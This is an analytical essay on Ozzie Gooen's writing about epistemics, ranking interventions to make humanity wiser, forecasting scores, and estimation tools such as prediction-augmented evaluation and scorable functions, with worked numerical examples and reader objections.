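# Ozzie Gooen on epistemic infrastructure and research into humanity's wisdom and intelligence

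## Who Ozzie Gooen is and what the essays mean by epistemics

Ozzie Gooen is a programmer and researcher who builds software for estimating uncertain quantities. He also writes about epistemics, the practices, tools and habits by which people, groups or machines come to hold accurate and useful beliefs. Most of his essays appeared on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a related site about rationality. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Gooen repeatedly argues there that epistemics deserves serious charitable funding, as well as research into which improvements are worth funding.

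Gooen announced Guesstimate, an app for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers, on the EA Forum on 30 December 2015. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the nonprofit he founded later, dates the startup to 2016 and says its main purpose was to help effective altruists compare causes. In 2017 Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. He started QURI in 2019 to research forecasting and build software for it, and left Oxford in 2020 to work there full time. The team stayed small. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), which announced the end of QURI's new research and development, he named two full-time colleagues over the years, Nuño Sempere on research and Slava Matyuhin on engineering, and counted more than 90 EA Forum posts.

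### Forecasts and how people score them

Much of Gooen's work starts from judgmental forecasting, in which people or AI systems use their judgment to assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a parliament will pass a bill by December. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If the bill passes in time, the forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

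Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80 percent likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying either 60 or 100 percent instead would raise the expected score to 0.20, which is worse.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 70 percent on each of a hundred questions, about seventy of the events occur. But when half of a hundred events occur, anyone can be calibrated by answering 50 percent every time, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

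Sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open run tournaments that score users on their accuracy across many topics. A crowd's combined forecast typically beats an individual's, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). In *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, a transcript edited by Jacob Lagerros, Gooen said that the Good Judgment Project, which grew out of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, picks its best performers in an open tournament. Companies then hire groups from a pool of around 125 of these "superforecasters", at a price Gooen estimated to be roughly $100,000.

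How informative a forecasting record is depends on the questions it covers. A reader commenting on *Epistemic Progress* (2020), the essay in which Gooen set out his vocabulary, worried that forecasting teams help choose their own questions and can improve their scores by including easy ones. The reader proposed an outside, adversarial question-setter, who might draw questions from each day's newspaper. A respondent agreed that Brier scores cannot fairly compare groups that answered different questions, but doubted that the main platforms choose questions to make themselves look good.

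Much of Gooen's motive for this work comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. This makes forecasting harder to use, because a forecast about the next century cannot be scored for decades. Commenters raised this problem on *ozziegooen's Shortform*, a running LessWrong page of brief notes. One gave the hypothetical example of a grant that changes a one-in-ten risk of existential catastrophe from AI by one in a million, a difference much smaller than the noise in the forecasts. Gooen replied that intermediate measures seem "pretty essential" in such cases, which concedes that forecasters cannot be scored directly, in time to help, on the quantity longtermists care about most.

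### "Effective epistemics" and "epistemic progress"

Gooen wrote *Epistemic Progress* in November 2020 because he was puzzled that the EA and rationality communities constantly discussed good judgment, yet he could find few long-term, full-time efforts to improve it. No team was listing large interventions and estimating their cost-effectiveness, as the Happier Lives Institute does for wellbeing. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute uses academic philosophy and economics to study how to do the most good, but no similar institute was working to formalize *The Sequences*, the essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky from which LessWrong grew. Gooen also saw very little work on what a good epistemic future might look like 10 to 200 years out.

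He put part of the blame on terminology. People used at least seven overlapping terms, including "epistemic rationality", "good judgment" and "decision making", and he expected different people to distinguish between them in conflicting ways. So he proposed two terms of his own, but said he was not very attached to the specifics.

The first, "effective epistemics", covers anything that in practice helps people, individually or in groups, to become "more correct about things for pragmatic purposes". The test is empirical, so purple hats would count if wearing them made people better at reaching the truth in ways that others could verify. Nutrition, room lighting, economic incentives, access to experts or an add-on for project-management software might also count. Gooen was thinking of machines as well as people.

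In Gooen's account, someone working on effective epistemics would mostly survey and rank the available options, leaving others to build the advanced systems. He gave the hypothetical example of a finding that forecasters who spent 30 hours studying information theory did 2 percent better in their later work. He expected the first estimates to be coarse, closer to longtermists' vague comparisons than to the detailed figures for lives saved per dollar in global health.

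Gooen keeps the definition broad deliberately. He described himself as "quite paranoid" about narrow definitions that would rule out strange but very successful interventions, and traced the worry to the management writer Peter Drucker. For example, a school that aims to get people into jobs may begin with teenagers because they offer the largest gains. Later, the better opportunity may be to teach night classes for adults, or to close the building and teach foreign students online. The school will miss both opportunities if it has come to see its goal as being a better high school than its rivals.

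The second term, "epistemic progress", refers to substantial changes in epistemic ability over time. Gooen presented it as a branch of progress studies, the study of how societies advance. He thought that field leaned towards science and engineering because those are easier to measure. He wrote that the Renaissance and the Enlightenment look in retrospect like large gains, and the internet like a mix of gains and losses. He wanted researchers to study future changes as well as past ones, and eventually to build indices of epistemic ability and track them across periods and communities. He defined the term loosely, allowing that it could also cover minor changes.

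Gooen preferred "epistemics" to "rationality", which he found more generic than he wanted, and to "institutional decision making", which he found more specific. He thought the choice mattered less than having some common term, since most of the findings would be the same under any of them. He also objected to "decision making" because he had concluded, from watching how Guesstimate worked in practice, that by the time someone is making an explicit decision, it is often too late. For example, a person may reason carefully about buying a house to shorten a commute without ever questioning the beliefs that led to the job and the commute.

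He also hoped the word would tilt research towards people and groups who are well calibrated instead of merely clever. A group that reasons very well but has a few serious epistemic faults could do damage in proportion to its ability. Gooen granted that a group with great epistemics could be destructive too, but thought that good epistemics might rule out one large class of failures, those caused by intense overconfidence. This is the most important of his reasons because it makes calibration part of the goal, which aiming only for raw intelligence would not do.

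The definition joins two standards, being correct and being practical, and a commenter asked which one Gooen meant, given that there are "useful falsehoods and useless truths". Gooen called the question really important and conceded that, because real people are bad at lying, a false belief sometimes has local benefits for the person who sincerely holds it. But he had meant to distinguish true beliefs that matter for important decisions from true beliefs that do not, a distinction he took from the book *How to Measure Anything*. He thought people could make a lot of progress by pursuing valuable truths before they reached "marginally valuable untruths". On this reading, beliefs must first be true and are then ranked by usefulness. That is a workable rule for choosing what to study, but it leaves open what to do when a falsehood would serve someone better. Gooen said he wanted to explore the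 question further.

Gooen gave a less satisfying answer elsewhere in the thread, when a commenter asked which useful truths the mainstream does not know. He replied that most people know very little of what they could find in books. The commenter pointed out that education, an old and very large institution, already exists to fix that, and that a small new movement claiming to do the job better should offer concrete examples. Gooen had referred only to his own blog posts in general.

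One reader compared the project to medicine, with a public-health wing for mass interventions and a clinical wing for the problems of particular people and teams. Gooen liked the comparison but said he cared less about persuading "the masses" of things already known than about raising the abilities of the best groups, which he thought still had a long way to go.

### "Wisdom and intelligence", and the case for a broad field

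Eleven months later, in October 2021, Gooen used a different label, "wisdom and intelligence", in *Prioritization Research for Advancing Wisdom and Intelligence*, a short essay built around five claims for comparing ways to make humanity wiser. The essay lists many possible interventions, such as teaching rationality, forecasting platforms and brain-computer interfaces, and a footnote defines "wisdom and intelligence" as the benefits they have in common. Gooen expected these to be some mix of calibration, accuracy on key beliefs, the ability to do intellectual work efficiently, and knowledge about important things. He added that he was really not sure about the definition and hoped further research would lead to better terminology.

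Defining a goal by what its means have in common makes those means easier to compare. A forecasting system and a course that reduces cognitive bias might both improve the same political decision, so we can compare them by that benefit. The drawback is that changing the list of means also changes the goal. Gooen mentioned in the comments that he had considered including recruitment (bringing more capable people into the work) but left it out because whether it belonged depended more heavily on how one defined the term. This omission matters because recruitment could greatly affect how well a group thinks.

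When a reader objected that smarter individuals do not automatically cooperate, Gooen said this tension was one reason he had written "wisdom" as well as "intelligence" and had referred to humanity as a whole. He thought improving both together across humanity would be much safer than raising the intelligence of many people in isolation.

In *Keeping "Epistemics" Broad*, posted on 3 June 2025, Gooen returned to the term "epistemics" and to his earlier worry about narrowness. He predicted that epistemics might become a more formal field and worried that people would define its boundaries badly. He warned those working on it against confining themselves to a single domain, such as human biases, judgmental forecasting or misinformation. He argued that nobody had much idea which inputs to human judgment deserved the most attention, because few analyses had tried to improve judgment across a large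 number of them. To show the breadth he had in mind, he asked the AI model Claude for a table of interventions in organizations, rated both on importance and on whether they counted as epistemics. He made small adjustments to the table and admitted that he was not thrilled with the result.

Gooen saw the difficulty in his own position, writing that if he were helping a team of researchers, he would offer them everything that made them more effective, whether or not it was "epistemics". A set of interests that call on overlapping expertise could still justify a separate field. This criterion differs from the one in 2021, when the interventions belonged together because they shared benefits. Interventions can share benefits without requiring the same expertise. Better air in an office and a better forecasting platform may both sharpen the same team's judgment, but hardly anyone is trained to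 supply both. A funder comparing grants can group them by benefit, while a university department or a professional community needs some common skill. Gooen's warning against early narrowing is strongest for the funder, who loses good options by drawing the line too soon, and gives a would-be specialist much less guidance about what to learn.

The post's only commenter reported from experience that competitive debating had improved people's technical reasoning but had sometimes deepened their confirmation bias, by giving them more tools to defend what they already believed. An intervention can therefore improve one component of good epistemics while worsening another.

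### How far "epistemic infrastructure" is Gooen's phrase

Gooen first used the term "infrastructure" in his writing about forecasting. In an early note on *ozziegooen's Shortform*, he mentioned "my overall project on forecasting infrastructure". Existing platforms mostly host questions with clearly verifiable answers, such as how many cars Tesla will sell in 2030. Gooen also wanted trustworthy answers to questions like how much value an organization has created. In *Introducing Foretold.io* (October 2019), which launched a registry for probability forecasts, he wrote that most recent forecasting projects were pursuing "domain-specific research, rather than technical infrastructure".

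The most careful account of "infrastructure" comes from the LessWrong writer Vaniver, the other speaker in the conversation that Lagerros edited. Vaniver used the word to mean tooling that lets people work in a shared space rather than individually. It need not be software. In Vaniver's view, the Good Judgment Project mattered because someone ran the tournament at all, and the code was a small part of that.

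Gooen himself has used the phrase "epistemic infrastructure" in passing. In a long June 2024 post on language models and forecasting, he used it in the caption to an illustration and again in a parenthesis, where he hoped that governments would have better epistemic infrastructure to restrain companies that know too much about their customers. He did not define it. None of the titles on his list of forum posts from December 2014 to December 2025 contains the phrase.

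It does appear as the title of a page on LongtermWiki, a reference site that the Foresight Institute called Gooen's main current project in a 2026 profile. That page is poor evidence of what he thinks, because he describes the wiki as written entirely by large language models and warns that an uncited percentage or grade on it "might well be a guess by Claude".

Other writers use the phrase for different purposes. In *Why democracies need epistemic infrastructures*, the political philosopher Lisa Herzog asks how democracies can use expert knowledge about a pandemic or the climate in their decisions without handing those decisions to experts. Herzog's book *Citizen Knowledge* (2023) also has a chapter on the epistemic infrastructure of democracy. Herzog focuses on what a whole citizenry needs to govern itself, whereas Gooen said in 2020 that he was more interested in what the best-informed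 groups could still learn to do. *The case for building more and better epistemic institutions*, which comes from closer to Gooen's circle, uses "epistemic institutions" to mean formal ways for the EA community to create and organize knowledge, including Metaculus, the EA Forum, conferences and surveys.

"Epistemic infrastructure" here means lasting, shared tools and institutions for forming accurate beliefs, such as forecasting platforms, estimation software and public databases. Gooen mostly described his projects of this kind in other words. Epistemics also includes private habits, such as a forecaster's habit of checking how often similar events have happened. A public record of those frequencies, maintained for other forecasters to use, would be infrastructure.

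## The case for ranking ways to make humanity wiser

Gooen's October 2021 essay is about how longtermist donors might choose among ways to make humanity wiser in the long run. They could fund better rationality teaching, a forecasting platform, or research on brain-computer interfaces. Gooen knew of no research comparing such different options. He proposed that effective altruists do some prioritization research, which compares ways of spending money or effort by how much good each is likely to do.

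Gooen thought this was urgent because effective altruists were already expanding their work on rationality, forecasting and institutional decision making, while mostly ignoring brain-computer interfaces and fundamental improvements to the internet. He didn't want them to spend heavily on one field and realize ten years later that they should have chosen another.

### One benefit that many interventions share

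A diagram in the essay shows arrows running from the interventions to a single intermediate good, "wisdom and intelligence", and from there to benefits for the world. Each intervention also has other effects. A brain implant might treat paralysis, for example, and online courses might raise wages. Gooen considered these side benefits more idiosyncratic. He thought researchers could directly compare the benefits that come through wisdom and intelligence.

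Gooen made this argument in words, but notation makes its structure clearer. Let g be the gain in wisdom and intelligence that an intervention produces per dollar, V the value of one unit of that gain, and s the value of the intervention's side benefits per dollar. The total good per dollar is g × V + s. V is the same for every intervention, so researchers only have to estimate it once, and when s is small, a funder can rank interventions by g alone. The funder needs V only to compare this kind of work with something else, such as buying malaria nets.

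Gooen ran into this problem in his own work. To estimate the value of his forecasting projects, he had to estimate how much a wiser humanity would be worth, and it felt "a bit silly" to tackle such a large question within forecasting research. Every other team in the area would have to make the same estimate.

Leaving out s has a drawback. Brobin (2026), in *What Are Other Ways of Comparing Interventions and Cause Areas?*, credited cost-benefit analysis with a consistent metric but warned that it can lead people to under-use interventions with many different good effects. Cleaner air would probably be under-used for this reason, since it protects people's lungs as well as their concentration. A funder can add the health benefits back in, but must first estimate V to convert wisdom and health into the same unit.

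### The candidates and the five claims

Gooen brainstormed 19 kinds of intervention and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Examples from the essay |
|---|---|
| Human and organizational | Rationality training and communities; institutional decision making; research on cognitive biases; studying what made Bell Labs work |
| Cultural and political | Free speech and protections for journalists; liberalism, as developed by Locke and Voltaire; defending society's ability to tell what is true |
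| Software and quantitative | AI for research, short of AGI; note-taking and collaboration tools; forecasting platforms; data analysis; online education |
| Hardware and medical | Cognition-enhancing drugs; better air and light; embryo selection; brain-computer interfaces; minds that run as software |

The essay describes all of these as possible candidates for substantial investment, but Gooen said in the comments that he had made the list broad to start a discussion and did not think every area deserved a lot of attention. He was "not particularly excited" about putting serious EA money into lifehacking (the drugs, air and light). He also didn't assume that effective altruists would do the work themselves, since funding existing organizations would be more practical in many areas.

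He then set out five claims and invited sceptics to attack them:

1. It makes sense, and is useful, to treat "wisdom and intelligence" or a close equivalent as one category.
2. Research can meaningfully compare different interventions within it.
3. Such research is challenging but probably feasible, and not dramatically harder than setting priorities in global health or existential risk.
4. People have done little of it so far, especially in public.
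5. The interventions are promising enough to justify significant work on ranking them.

The third claim is more optimistic than Gooen was eleven months earlier in *Epistemic Progress*, where he guessed that estimating the effects of epistemic interventions would be harder than calculating cost-effectiveness for human welfare. The two statements are compatible, because "harder" need not mean "dramatically harder", but they leave it unclear how much difficulty he expected.

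One reader responded to the fourth claim by linking to their earlier piece, which had rated funding opportunities in rationality and democracy by importance, tractability and neglectedness, the three factors effective altruists commonly use to compare causes. Gooen called it extremely relevant. Another reader pointed out that probability theory and causal inference came out of mathematics and economics departments, and wondered how new the field was. Gooen answered that people had made a great deal of progress over the last few hundred years, but that hardly anyone had formally compared the ways of making more. That is a fair reply, and the objection doesn't refute the fourth claim as narrowly as he stated it.

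### GiveWell, health economics and the missing measure

Gooen admitted that nobody had a good way of measuring wisdom and intelligence, but he noted that GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does, had met scepticism in its early years for similar reasons. He said that quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a common measure in health economics, had also taken a long time to win acceptance. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. A treatment that gives a patient four extra years at half of full health produces two QALYs, which a health service can compare with the results of a different treatment. Gooen added that the EA and rationality communities now had hundreds of person-years of experience in prioritization research, and at least a dozen projects specializing in specific domains, such as Animal Charity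 Evaluators.

The history is a good reason not to dismiss the idea just because it sounds impossible. But health economists started with an advantage. Deaths and years of life are easy to count, and researchers can ask people how many years they would give up to be free of an illness. Humanity's wisdom has no equally solid measure. The closest is a forecasting score, which covers one component of what Gooen had in mind, and only on questions that somebody can eventually settle.

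Units are another difficulty. *General capability*, an essay about measuring AI systems, argues that a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The scale has equal steps because its designers built it that way. A "2 percent improvement" in judgment may likewise mean different things for a novice and an expert.

The interventions and numbers in this example are invented for illustration and do not come from Gooen. Suppose a donor can spend $1 million on either of two interventions, and one unit of benefit equals a 100 percent improvement in one person's judgment. Intervention A trains 200 decision makers and improves each one's judgment by 2 percent, for 200 × 0.02 = 4 units. Intervention B reaches 10,000 members of the public and improves each one's judgment by 0.1 percent, for 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 units. B wins on this measure whatever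 a unit is worth, so the donor can choose between A and B without knowing V, as Gooen's argument implies.

If the decisions of the people in A matter five times as much as those of the people in B, A's 4 units count as 20, and A leads by 20 to 10. A overtakes B once the weight passes 2.5. If the weights are equal but B takes 30 years to produce its gain, and there is only a 30 percent chance that the work will stay relevant that long, B's expected gain falls to 3 units and A leads by 4 to 3. A overtakes B once that chance drops below 40 percent.

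Neither change affects the percentages that an experimenter would measure. The ranking depends on whose judgment improves and when, and reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of 2.5 about how much it matters whose judgment improves. This weakens the claim that researchers need to estimate V only once, because if a unit is worth more in a minister than in a voter, they have to estimate part of V again for every comparison.

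Adding up individuals' wisdom is also questionable. A cabinet of well-calibrated ministers can decide badly if none of them will contradict the prime minister, and a crowd of mediocre forecasters can do well if someone averages their answers. One reader on LessWrong thought of wisdom and intelligence as properties of individuals, and suspected that improving group decisions was different enough to be a separate cause. Gooen expected a lot of overlap and thought it was too early to split the research. He listed how to quantify group wisdom as an open question. It needs to be answered before most of his other open questions, because the sums above have no clear meaning without an answer.

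Even the costs are uncertain. The example gives A and B the same price, but *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* notes that decision makers often don't know what a method costs, so they cannot tell whether its gains in accuracy outweigh that cost. It recommends research on what specific methods cost to use and their expected value. That work is much more modest than ranking 19 fields, and a ranking would need it anyway.

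### Objections from readers, and Gooen's replies

One reader thought the proposal depended on an unstated sixth claim, that the categories differ enough in long-term impact for a ranking to be useful. The reader doubted this because they expected individual grant proposals to vary much more than whole categories. They also thought the categories complement one another, so success in one tends to go with success in others. They asked why funders shouldn't support all the categories and judge each project on its merits.

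Gooen agreed that funders would probably want to support several areas, or all of them, but he expected some to be far better than others. He guessed that a single area might deserve 70 percent of the funding and that several would deserve less than 5 percent of what remained. If the areas were roughly equal, he would want more prioritization research in total, because funders shouldn't overlook any of them.

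The first part of this reply is a guess, as Gooen said, and he suggested surveying longtermists to begin testing it. The second part doesn't work, because if areas are equal on average while projects within them vary widely, a funder should spend the research budget on vetting projects, and a ranking of areas would be nearly useless. Gooen also doesn't answer the objection about complements, which is a problem for any sum of units. A forecasting platform may achieve very little until some institution learns to use forecasts, so its value depends on what else the donor funds.

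A reader on LessWrong proposed learning by doing, with perhaps 15 experimental grants of $5,000 to $15,000 each. The reader thought this would teach funders more per dollar than a traditional cost-effectiveness analysis, although combining the two would probably be best. Gooen replied that such experiments were possible in only a few of the areas, and that people had already run many, often at much greater expense. He supported more research to decide whether experiments were the best way forward, while the reader supported more experiments to decide the same thing. Gooen is right that small experiments don't suit every area, since $15,000 would not pay for a useful trial of a brain implant or of press freedom, but the reader's plan looks sensible for courses and software.

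Another reader suspected that the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area owes its impressive results to the talent and motivation of the people it attracts, in which case funding a copy of LessWrong elsewhere would not reproduce them. Gooen accepted that the existing community accounted for much of the value, perhaps the vast majority. The two ended up fairly close, as both were willing to spend heavily on strengthening people and institutions that had already proved themselves. But selection effects make it harder to rank ways of making humanity wiser. If graduates of a rationality course do better than everyone else, the difference may only reflect who signs up. Researchers can address this by assigning course places at random, but they can't use that method to measure the effects of liberalism.

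#### Incentives, resistance and time

The most fundamental objection was that ignorance may not be the main problem. One reader wrote that it is often clear what would serve the common good, but society fails to do it because many individuals don't want to. Gooen conceded that wisdom and intelligence would not be that important if people generally knew what to do and just wouldn't do it. But he thought such cases "highly unusual", and said that most big coordination problems he had seen involved considerable "confusion, deception, and stupidity".

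He gave no examples, and deception is an odd thing to cite for his side of the argument, because people usually deceive others for a reason. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes political and self-serving incentives that distort what people believe, and warns that these won't automatically go away. If so, the confusion that Gooen observed comes partly from these incentives, and people will resist a better forecasting tool just as they resist the truth it reports.

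Gooen could give a stronger reply. rosehadshar (2026) pointed out in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a note written in half an hour, that control of information has played a significant role in coups and in the decline of democracies. People who want to seize power often need others to be misinformed, so better public knowledge can thwart them without changing their motives. This argument supports part of Gooen's position, but mainly the case for interventions that improve public information. It does little to support training that improves the judgment of whoever is in charge. A commenter on the 2021 essay made a similar distinction. The commenter suggested that if a few decision makers will shape the long run, improving their judgment and benevolence could be extremely valuable, but if many competing groups will shape it, better ways of coordinating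 may matter more.

Another reader accepted most of the argument but rejected the fifth claim, because changing a society's values and habits is hard. The reader thought that many powerful groups are already trying, that people often see a new attempt as a political threat and resist it, and that little time was left.

A third participant replied that some of the interventions, particularly the medical and hardware ones, do not involve changing culture, and Gooen agreed. This is true, but it helps less than it seems to. Brain-computer interfaces avoid the resistance but take a long time to develop, and time is short. Genetic modification provokes plenty of resistance too, and one commenter compared it to eugenics. Gooen said its political problems were substantial. He thought the easy position was to avoid it entirely, and saw no reason for its problems to count against the other interventions.

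Gooen thought that work on wisdom and intelligence would probably not be particularly useful if AGI were five years away, but would matter a great deal if it were 30 to 100 years away or more. He thought that even a chance below 30 percent of AGI being at least 30 years away was "considerable".

This is a good reason not to abandon the field, since a 30 percent chance of a very large benefit can be worth funding. It is a much weaker reason to pursue the slow interventions on his list. In the worked example, a 30 percent chance was enough to rank B below A, and the same discount applies to anything that takes decades, including embryo selection and most cultural change. Gooen writes in a footnote that longtermists would probably have a "higher discount rate" than others and could therefore consider slower interventions. He presumably meant a lower one, since a high discount rate shrinks distant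 benefits. But even someone who fully values the far future must multiply a slow project's benefits by the chance that it finishes in time to matter. Gooen has since become more pessimistic about that chance, and in June 2026 he cited growing concern about short timelines when he left QURI for AI safety work.

#### Intelligence in the service of bad ends

One reader cited the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and observed that highly intelligent people in history had pursued completely different aims. The reader also thought greater intelligence might help people contain those who are clever and unscrupulous.

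Gooen raised a more specific danger while answering someone else. He wrote that people are arguably motivated to build machine learning systems by the wish to accelerate wisdom and intelligence, and that he did not want to accelerate machine learning at that point. His solution was to go ahead slowly "and with extra deliberation". He noted that research on AI safety and on biological risks can also do severe harm if done badly, and that ignoring the whole area seemed risky too.

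That is reasonable advice for a grantmaker, but it does not fix the ranking. A score that counts only gains in ability would put powerful AI systems near the top, and grantmakers would have to do the deliberation separately. A usable score needs a term for expected harm, which may be as hard to estimate as the benefit. Gooen included calibration in the goal, but that does not protect against well-calibrated people with bad intentions.

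### Whether anyone has produced the ranking

No one appears to have published the comparison that Gooen proposed. He intended to write about some of his open questions later, but judging by their titles, none of the 20 posts he published on the EA Forum between June 2024 and June 2026 is such a ranking. The closest is a table he made with Claude in 2025, which has no common unit and isn't based on any study of costs.

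His AI-written reference site also comes close, because every page has an importance rating. On Longterm Wiki's *AI-Augmented Forecasting* page, the technique scores 61 for importance, but the fields for tractability and neglectedness are blank. A donor can't decide where the next dollar should go from importance alone, since an enormous problem may be hopeless or already well funded. The score may also be just a language model's guess.

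Forethought made a more careful but narrower attempt, covering only work that uses AI to improve how society forms beliefs. It favours projects that more computing power won't make unnecessary and that companies have little commercial reason to pursue. It also favours projects that show AI companies and governments how useful AI advice could be. Two that meet these criteria are running experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth in areas that are hard to check, and using AI to generate and settle large numbers of forecasting questions. These are rules of thumb for choosing among similar projects. They produce no common score and can't be used to compare a forecasting benchmark with a school curriculum, which is the sort of comparison Gooen wanted.

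The capacity to do this research may have shrunk since 2021. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had a team that set priorities among global catastrophic risks. Gooen was "a bit sad" to learn that the funder had disbanded or restructured the team in mid-2025, with most of its members apparently moving to other parts of the organization. He thought large projects in that kind of prioritization would probably need a team, and he wasn't sure who else could take them on.

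## How estimation and forecasting tools are meant to help, and what AI changes

Ordinary forecasting tournaments leave out many of the questions Gooen cares about, such as how much value a charity created last year or whether a research paper was any good, because no event will settle them. Much of his work on tools is an attempt to extend forecasting to these questions.

### Forecasting what a trusted judge would say

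In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) proposed having forecasters predict a person's considered judgment. In his example, Samantha rates research papers from 1 to 10. People trust her reviews, but she can't read everything. So forecasters predict her rating of each of 100 papers, and at the end of the month she reviews ten of them, picked at random. The forecasters don't know which ten, so they have a reason to try on all 100. After several rounds, observers can see how closely the forecasts match her ratings, and can start to rely on the forecasts for papers she never reads.

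The savings can be large. Suppose a foundation wants to judge 1,000 past projects, and a proper evaluation costs $1,000 per project. Evaluating them all would cost $1 million. Evaluating 50 at random would cost $50,000, and buying one $20 forecast for each of the 1,000 would add $20,000, for a total of $70,000. The foundation could buy up to 47 forecasts per project and still spend less than it would on evaluating them all.

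Paying the forecasters is awkward, though. If the foundation pays only for accuracy, it can pay only for forecasts on the 50 projects that have a result. To average $20 a forecast overall, it must pay an average of $400 for each of those forecasts and nothing for the rest. A smaller sample would make each payment larger but less likely.

The scheme also relies on the evaluator being right, because the forecasts estimate what Samantha would say. If she overrates long papers, good forecasters will learn to overrate them too, including papers she never reads. One remedy is to make each judgment more careful. Gooen suggested that a reviewer with so few papers to judge could spend 40 hours on each instead of 4.

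Samantha must also judge consistently for years. Gooen expected many individuals to drop out, so he preferred organizations as judges. She must also resist influence from the forecasters, who might write summaries that save her time but slant her ratings. A commenter raised a related problem with markets that guide decisions. If traders can profit from what they know about an option only when someone chooses it, they have a reason to promote it. Gooen expected more progress on such problems from experiments than from theory.

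### The 2019 test

Gooen and colleagues tried the idea in 2019 and published the results in Part 2 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Their judge, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialization favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes making a first estimate of each claim. Nineteen forecasters, recruited mainly through EA-related events and forecasting platforms, then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each. She researched eight of the ten claims, drawn at random, in six hours.

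The organizers used a logarithmic score, on which 0 is perfect and lower is worse. The forecasters' combined predictions averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for putting 70 percent on an event that happens. Van Nostrand's first estimates averaged around −4, roughly the score for putting 5 percent on such an event. A three-minute guess should be easy to beat, but a second group, hired through a crowdwork site, also scored around −4. Those workers didn't know who the judge was, so their score is weak evidence of how much forecasting skill matters.

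The forecasters cost 20 percent more per question than Van Nostrand, even without counting the organizers' time. According to Part 1 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, each dollar spent on them bought a little under three quarters as much information as a dollar spent on her. Together, these figures imply that they supplied about 87 percent of the information she would have. At that cost, the illustrative foundation would spend $1.25 million to forecast 1,000 projects and judge 50, more than it would spend to judge them all.

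So the method is worth its cost only if forecasts become much cheaper. That might be possible, because most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each question. If all 19 forecasters cost the same, two would cost about 13 percent as much as an evaluation, and the foundation's bill would fall to roughly $176,000. But the first person to forecast most questions was one of the best in the group, so two typical forecasters might do worse.

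The organizers called the project an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment. They added the comparison group afterwards and doubled the forecasters' pay after seeing the results. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' comments, with the opinions and probabilities removed, before she judged the claims, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were predicting. She seemed consistent when she rechecked her work, but the trial didn't test whether she was right. As a remedy, the organizers considered asking forecasters for their own beliefs too, and giving more weight to anyone who could predict her well and still disagreed. They also worried that the most important questions might be the hardest to outsource.

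### One formula for many questions

Forecasts also take less work if each submission covers many questions. Gooen proposed such submissions in *Scorable Functions* (2024). A scorable function is code that returns a forecast for any input the question allows. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90 percent chance of happening this year, and would lower that steadily to 10 percent by the end of the year if the event hadn't happened. Instead of updating the number every week, the forecaster submits p = 0.9 − 0.8t, where t is the fraction of the year that has passed. The platform runs the formula whenever somebody wants a forecast, and scores it once the outcome is known.

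In a more ambitious example, forecasters predict life expectancy for any country in any year from 2025 to 2100. With 190 countries, one submission contains 14,440 forecasts. A function can also take other events as inputs, for example to forecast inflation given a particular interest rate and unemployment rate, which matters to anyone choosing between policies.

A commenter objected that few forecasters think in functions. For example, the commenter might expect life expectancy to follow its past trend until a cure for cancer around 2030 adds three years in rich countries, and thought a sentence would express that better than code. Gooen replied that nobody can score the sentence until it specifies the size of the jump and the uncertainty. He thought a simple trend with the right uncertainty would capture about 90 percent of the benefit anyway.

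Progress in language models later made him "much less enamored" of the idea. He now expected people to ask a model for a forecast when they needed one, and the model to do most of the forecasting work at that point. It would then make sense to score the model itself.

### What Gooen expected from AI in 2024

In his June 2024 post, Gooen argued that language models could take over almost every step of forecasting, from writing questions to resolving them, though not always cheaply or well. He also thought models would be easier to study than people. A researcher can run the same model 500 times, or change one thing and run it again.

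A model could do Samantha's job. A platform could ask forecasters to predict a particular AI system's answer, averaged over 20 runs, rather than whether people will consider a project a failure. Forecasters could test this judge in advance by giving it imaginary news. The judge would be cheap and consistent, but forecasters would still be learning to predict its mistakes.

The main benefit Gooen claimed was that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes. He also expected more capable organizations to coordinate better and fight fewer wars. He thought developers could limit the harm from this work by using their own tools to judge whether to continue, and stopping if the answer was no. That safeguard works only if the tools are accurate on a very hard question and every developer acts on the answer.

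He also expected better forecasts to encourage experiments. Suppose ten risky projects cost $1 million each, and one will return $8 million and the rest nothing. A funder who can't tell them apart would lose $2 million by backing all ten, so backs none. If a forecaster can rule out five of the failures, the funder can back the remaining five for $5 million and get $8 million back, so goes ahead.

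Prediction markets have stayed niche, but Gooen expected AI forecasts to spread much further, because other software can use them directly. They could inform small, repeated decisions that would never justify a market, such as how to budget a project or handle an unusual insurance claim. An AI forecaster also needs no prize money and can produce forecasts on demand.

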